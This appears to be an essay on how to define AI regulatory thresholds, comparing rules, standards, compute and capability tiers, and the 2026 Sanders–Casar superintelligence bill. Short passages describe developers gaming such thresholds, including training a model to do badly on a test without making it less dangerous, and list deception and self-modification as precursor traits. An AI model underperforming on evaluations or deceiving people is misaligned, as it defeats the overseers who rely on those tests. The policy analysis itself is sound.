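Laws often work even though the people they bind would disagree about particular cases. Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar, analysed in 1992 how lawmakers choose between rules and standards. When lawmakers write a rule, they decide in advance what is forbidden, such as driving above 55 miles per hour. If they write a standard instead, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a judge decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive for the road and weather. A rule need not contain a number, since "no left turn" is also a rule.

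Kaplow compared the costs. Lawmakers spend more on writing a rule, because they must research the question beforehand, but everyone spends less on applying it. In simplified form, a rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases is greater than

n = (Fᵣ − Fₛ) / (cₛ − cᵣ),

where Fᵣ and Fₛ are the costs of setting up the rule and the standard, and cᵣ and cₛ are the costs of applying each to one case. Suppose a regulator needs $20 million to develop a numerical test for dangerous models and $100,000 each time it runs the test. An expert panel costs $1 million to set up and $2 million per model. The two cost the same at 10 models. If the test stays valid for five years and developers submit 15 models a year, the test costs $27.5 million and the panel $151 million. But if the test becomes outdated after a year in which developers submit only six models, it costs $20.6 million and the panel $13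 million.

A panel can therefore make a tier work without prior agreement, provided everyone accepts its decisions. Companies in one country usually have to accept them, but rival governments do not, and in 1932 no judge had authority over the delegations. Before a developer spends a billion dollars on a model, it will also want to know whether the panel is likely to let it sell the result.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* raises a further objection about bans on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). Courts can tolerate ambiguity in ordinary crimes because their mistakes don't end civilisation, but a law against catastrophic AI has to act before the harm. This is a good objection to leaving the question to courts, but a panel can decide before release, just as American regulators judge whether a drug is safe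 and effective before a company may sell it. Their legal standard is in words, but they have adopted a number to keep their decisions consistent. They normally look for trial results that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the drug did nothing.

### Features that look all-or-nothing

Some features seem to be either present or absent. Representative Casar says his bill with Senator Sanders targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed a similar "red line", a limit no AI system should cross. Under it, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

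Drafters who draw the line at whether any person took part would still have to specify how much involvement is enough, because involvement comes in degrees. Otherwise, a developer could easily get back to the permitted side. Suppose building a new model takes 10,000 decisions and AI systems make them all. If the company then pays one employee to approve the week's decisions every Friday, a person is involved again, but the process is no safer unless that employee understands the decisions and can refuse them.

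A ban on any amount of something is harder to evade than a ban on only its complete form. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, so a country cannot comply by testing a smaller bomb. An equivalent rule for AI would ban any use of AI in AI research, even to correct the spelling in a researcher's notes. The dangerous amount of automation is somewhere between a spelling checker and a laboratory that runs without people, so neither a ban on any automation nor a ban on complete automation would set the limit in the right place.

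Some facts about how a company sets up a system are close to all-or-nothing, such as whether an agent has permission to read its own weights or whether the company has published a model's weights. Drafters can attach duties to such facts without a number. However, these facts concern access to a capability and don't show how dangerous the capability is.

### Lines fixed by comparison or purpose

Geologists rank minerals on the Mohs scale by which one scratches which. Two strangers can apply the threshold "harder than quartz" with a piece of quartz, without measuring anything. Quartz is number 7 on the scale, but the number only marks its place in the order. An agreed threshold can therefore be set by an example instead of a quantity.

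Drafters could use an existing AI model in place of the quartz. A tier for models "more capable in biology than Model X" contains no score, and Anthropic already reasons this way when it compares a new model with one it has examined. But AI models are less consistent than minerals. If Model X completes 12 of 20 tasks and the new model completes 13, the difference may be luck. The new model may also be better at virology and worse at chemistry. Testers would have to decide how big a lead counts and how much weight to give each field, so they would need numbers for the test even though the definition has none.

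A human expert can also serve as the example. Karnofsky mostly chose tripwires by asking what would happen if an AI system had the abilities of a certain kind of expert and many users could run copies of it. Experts differ, but degrees and years of practice help two evaluators choose similar people, so the comparison works well for a tier about advising novices. It works poorly for a tier about superintelligence, because no expert is comparable to the system. This is presumably why Karnofsky uses quantities in tripwires for the few abilities far beyond any expert's.

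Purpose can also define a category, as it does for chemical weapons under the general-purpose criterion. This would work for a laboratory that trained a model only to make viruses deadlier, because records and witnesses could reveal that aim. But the developer of a general-purpose model wants to sell it for almost every use, so purpose does not separate its dangerous abilities from the rest.

### Vague boundaries

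Perhaps people can sort cases the same way without agreeing on a dividing line. Everyone can tell a heap of sand from three grains, even though nobody can say how many grains make a heap. A vague tier would likewise work if every AI system were either clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

But developers improve their models gradually. Suppose a company releases 20 versions of a model, each so little better than the last that no evaluator can tell the two apart. Version 20 can clearly guide a novice through making a weapon, although version 1 clearly could not. The company can defend each new version as hardly different from one that officials have already allowed. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, and officials who accept it at every step will end up allowing version 20.

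Officials could use a test score to stop the series at version 13, for example, though the score would not prove that version 12 was harmless. They could also stop it without a score by applying the stricter duties to the earliest version they cannot confidently clear, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Evaluators might still disagree about whether doubt should begin at version 8 or version 10, but those versions are probably harmless, so a wrong choice would probably lead to some unnecessary precautions.

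This solution works better for safeguards than for outright bans, because extra security for a harmless model costs money, while banning the model deprives people of its benefits. Governments in a treaty might also doubt foreign models more readily than their own. An agreed number is therefore most useful when crossing the line has severe consequences and the parties distrust one another.

### Goodhart's law and numbers without categories

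The opposite argument is that numbers fail without categories. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. He was writing about monetary policy, but "Goodhart's law" now describes any measure that becomes less reliable when people have a reason to meet it.

Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised a laboratory emissions test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators acted against the company in 2015 under a qualitative rule that bans devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. They also needed measurements, because researchers had discovered the problem by testing cars on the road.

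An AI developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10^25, then spend the money it saved on more computation when people use the model. It could also train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less dangerous. The developer would have complied with a law that consisted only of the number, but if the law also described the danger, officials could investigate and change the test.

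Defenders of numbers can reply that companies also exploit words. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* predicts that companies would get around fuzzy definitions, and it proposes crisp thresholds instead. Without changing its model, a company can have a lawyer argue that the model helps an attacker "significantly" but not "substantially". To stay below a compute threshold, a developer at least has to train with less compute, which may slow it down. Regulators can make numerical tests harder to exploit by keeping the questions secret or using several measures. But they would still need a description of the danger to know whether a better score meant a safer model.

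### The bill to ban superintelligence

The central ban in Sanders and Casar's bill contains no number. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 as a law against "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, more specifically describes a ban on systems that have, or "can easily be modified" to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks".

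The definition had changed by the time Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Suppose officials list 50 kinds of mental work, and a system beats skilled professionals in 20, equals them in 10 and does worse in the other 20. The early wording probably covers this system, because it equals or beats professionals in 30 kinds of work, which is a broad range. The later wording does not, because the system beats them in fewer than half. But if officials compare the system with average adults, it might do better in 45 and meet both definitions. The result also depends on how officials divide the list, since splitting mathematics into ten branches would give it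 ten times the weight.

Scher and colleagues avoid the counting by defining superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but a system would not meet this definition if people remained better at a single task. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill, lists several characteristics and requires a system to have all of them, or be easy to modify so that it does.

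A system can instead meet Sanders and Casar's alternative definition, which the early summary gives as "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Most people would recognise such a system after it had acted, but nobody can safely test for that capability beforehand. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* therefore argues that laws should ban concrete precursors, as nuclear treaties have done. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, based on physics and engineering, but nobody knows a comparable figure for AI.

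Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The press release supports this objection, saying that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Even a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. The sponsors may well want to stop some existing models, but Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Somebody would therefore have to decide how much deception or weapons help is too much.

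The bill does use a number for its temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop immediately and not resume until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. A compute threshold makes sense here because companies would need to know on the first day whether to stop, before the department could issue any interpretation.

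Vague wording is riskier in a criminal law. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain people who violated the ban recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. American courts can strike down criminal laws that fail to give fair notice of what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a clause that increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and decide how much risk was enough. The Court distinguished the clause from laws that apply words like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A ban based on what a system did in specified tests would therefore probably be safer from legal challenge than one based on an imagined takeover.

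The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass Congress, and Tom's Guide says it remains in committee. A similar British bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, also has little chance because it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

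### Calls for red lines

Published calls for red lines have the same mixture of clear and vague terms. The Beijing scientists also wanted no AI system to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses". Testers would need to decide what "substantially" and "serious" mean before applying either line. The line on self-copying is easier to check, because an auditor can see whether a system has access to its own weights.

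A later call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, quoted in a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories don't say what share of scientists or voters would be enough. That vagueness would favour caution, because the ban would continue while people argued about whether the conditions had been met.

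In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational". It suggested examples but left governments to set the exact limits, which is the difficult part of the drafting.

### Three systems under four rules

Three invented systems show how much the choice of rule matters. The first is a biological design model trained on genetic sequences with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download it, and a trained virologist can use it to design a more transmissible virus. The second is a large general model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with a log-perplexity of 0.66. It could do a leading specialist's work in biology or hacking, but filters block dangerous requests, only vetted customers have access, and the company protects the weights well. The third is an older model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a log-perplexity of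 0.90. It usually fails at difficult hacking tasks, but its user can make thousands of attempts.

| Rule | Biological design model | Large model with safeguards | Older model with heavy computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: at least 10^25 FLOP in training | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Perplexity: log-perplexity below 0.70 on a shared test of code | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
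| Capability tier: can do work in pathogen design or hacking that otherwise needs a leading specialist | Covered | Covered | Depends on how many attempts the tester allows |
| Harm figure: as released, poses a material risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Covered if attackers could probably make the virus | Not covered while the safeguards work | Covered if attackers could afford the attempts and the target is important enough |

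The compute rule misses the biological model because training on specialised genetic data took little compute, and the perplexity rule misses it because a test on computer code doesn't measure its skill. A perplexity test on genetic sequences would give a meaningful score, but regulators could not compare it with a limit set for code. The capability tier covers the model because a virologist can test the ability that matters. The harm figure depends on that ability and also on how many people could grow and spread what the model designs, which is much harder to estimate.

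The large model's capability tier doesn't match its harm figure because only the harm figure reflects the safeguards. If a thief copied the weights, the expected harm could rise suddenly, even though the model's training compute, perplexity and capability would stay the same. A duty to protect the weights should therefore depend on capability, since a thief gets the model without the company's filters. Decisions about which customers may use the model can reasonably depend on the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

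The older model is the hardest to classify. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters and processes 10 million tokens in each attempt to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. The attacker runs the program on private computers, so failed attempts alert nobody, and software checks automatically whether an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. Together they use about

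10,000 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 0.25% of the model's training compute. Even a compute rule that counted use as well as training would leave the model below 10^25. The perplexity rule also misses the change, because extra attempts don't alter how well the model predicts text.

The capability tier could cover the older model, but only if the tester made enough attempts. At $1 per million tokens, each attempt costs $10. A tester with $1,000 could make 100 attempts, with less than a 5% chance that any would succeed, whereas a criminal group with $100,000 would almost certainly succeed. Drafters could avoid putting a number in the tier's definition by requiring tests "with as much computation as a criminal group could afford", but the tester would still have to choose an amount before starting.
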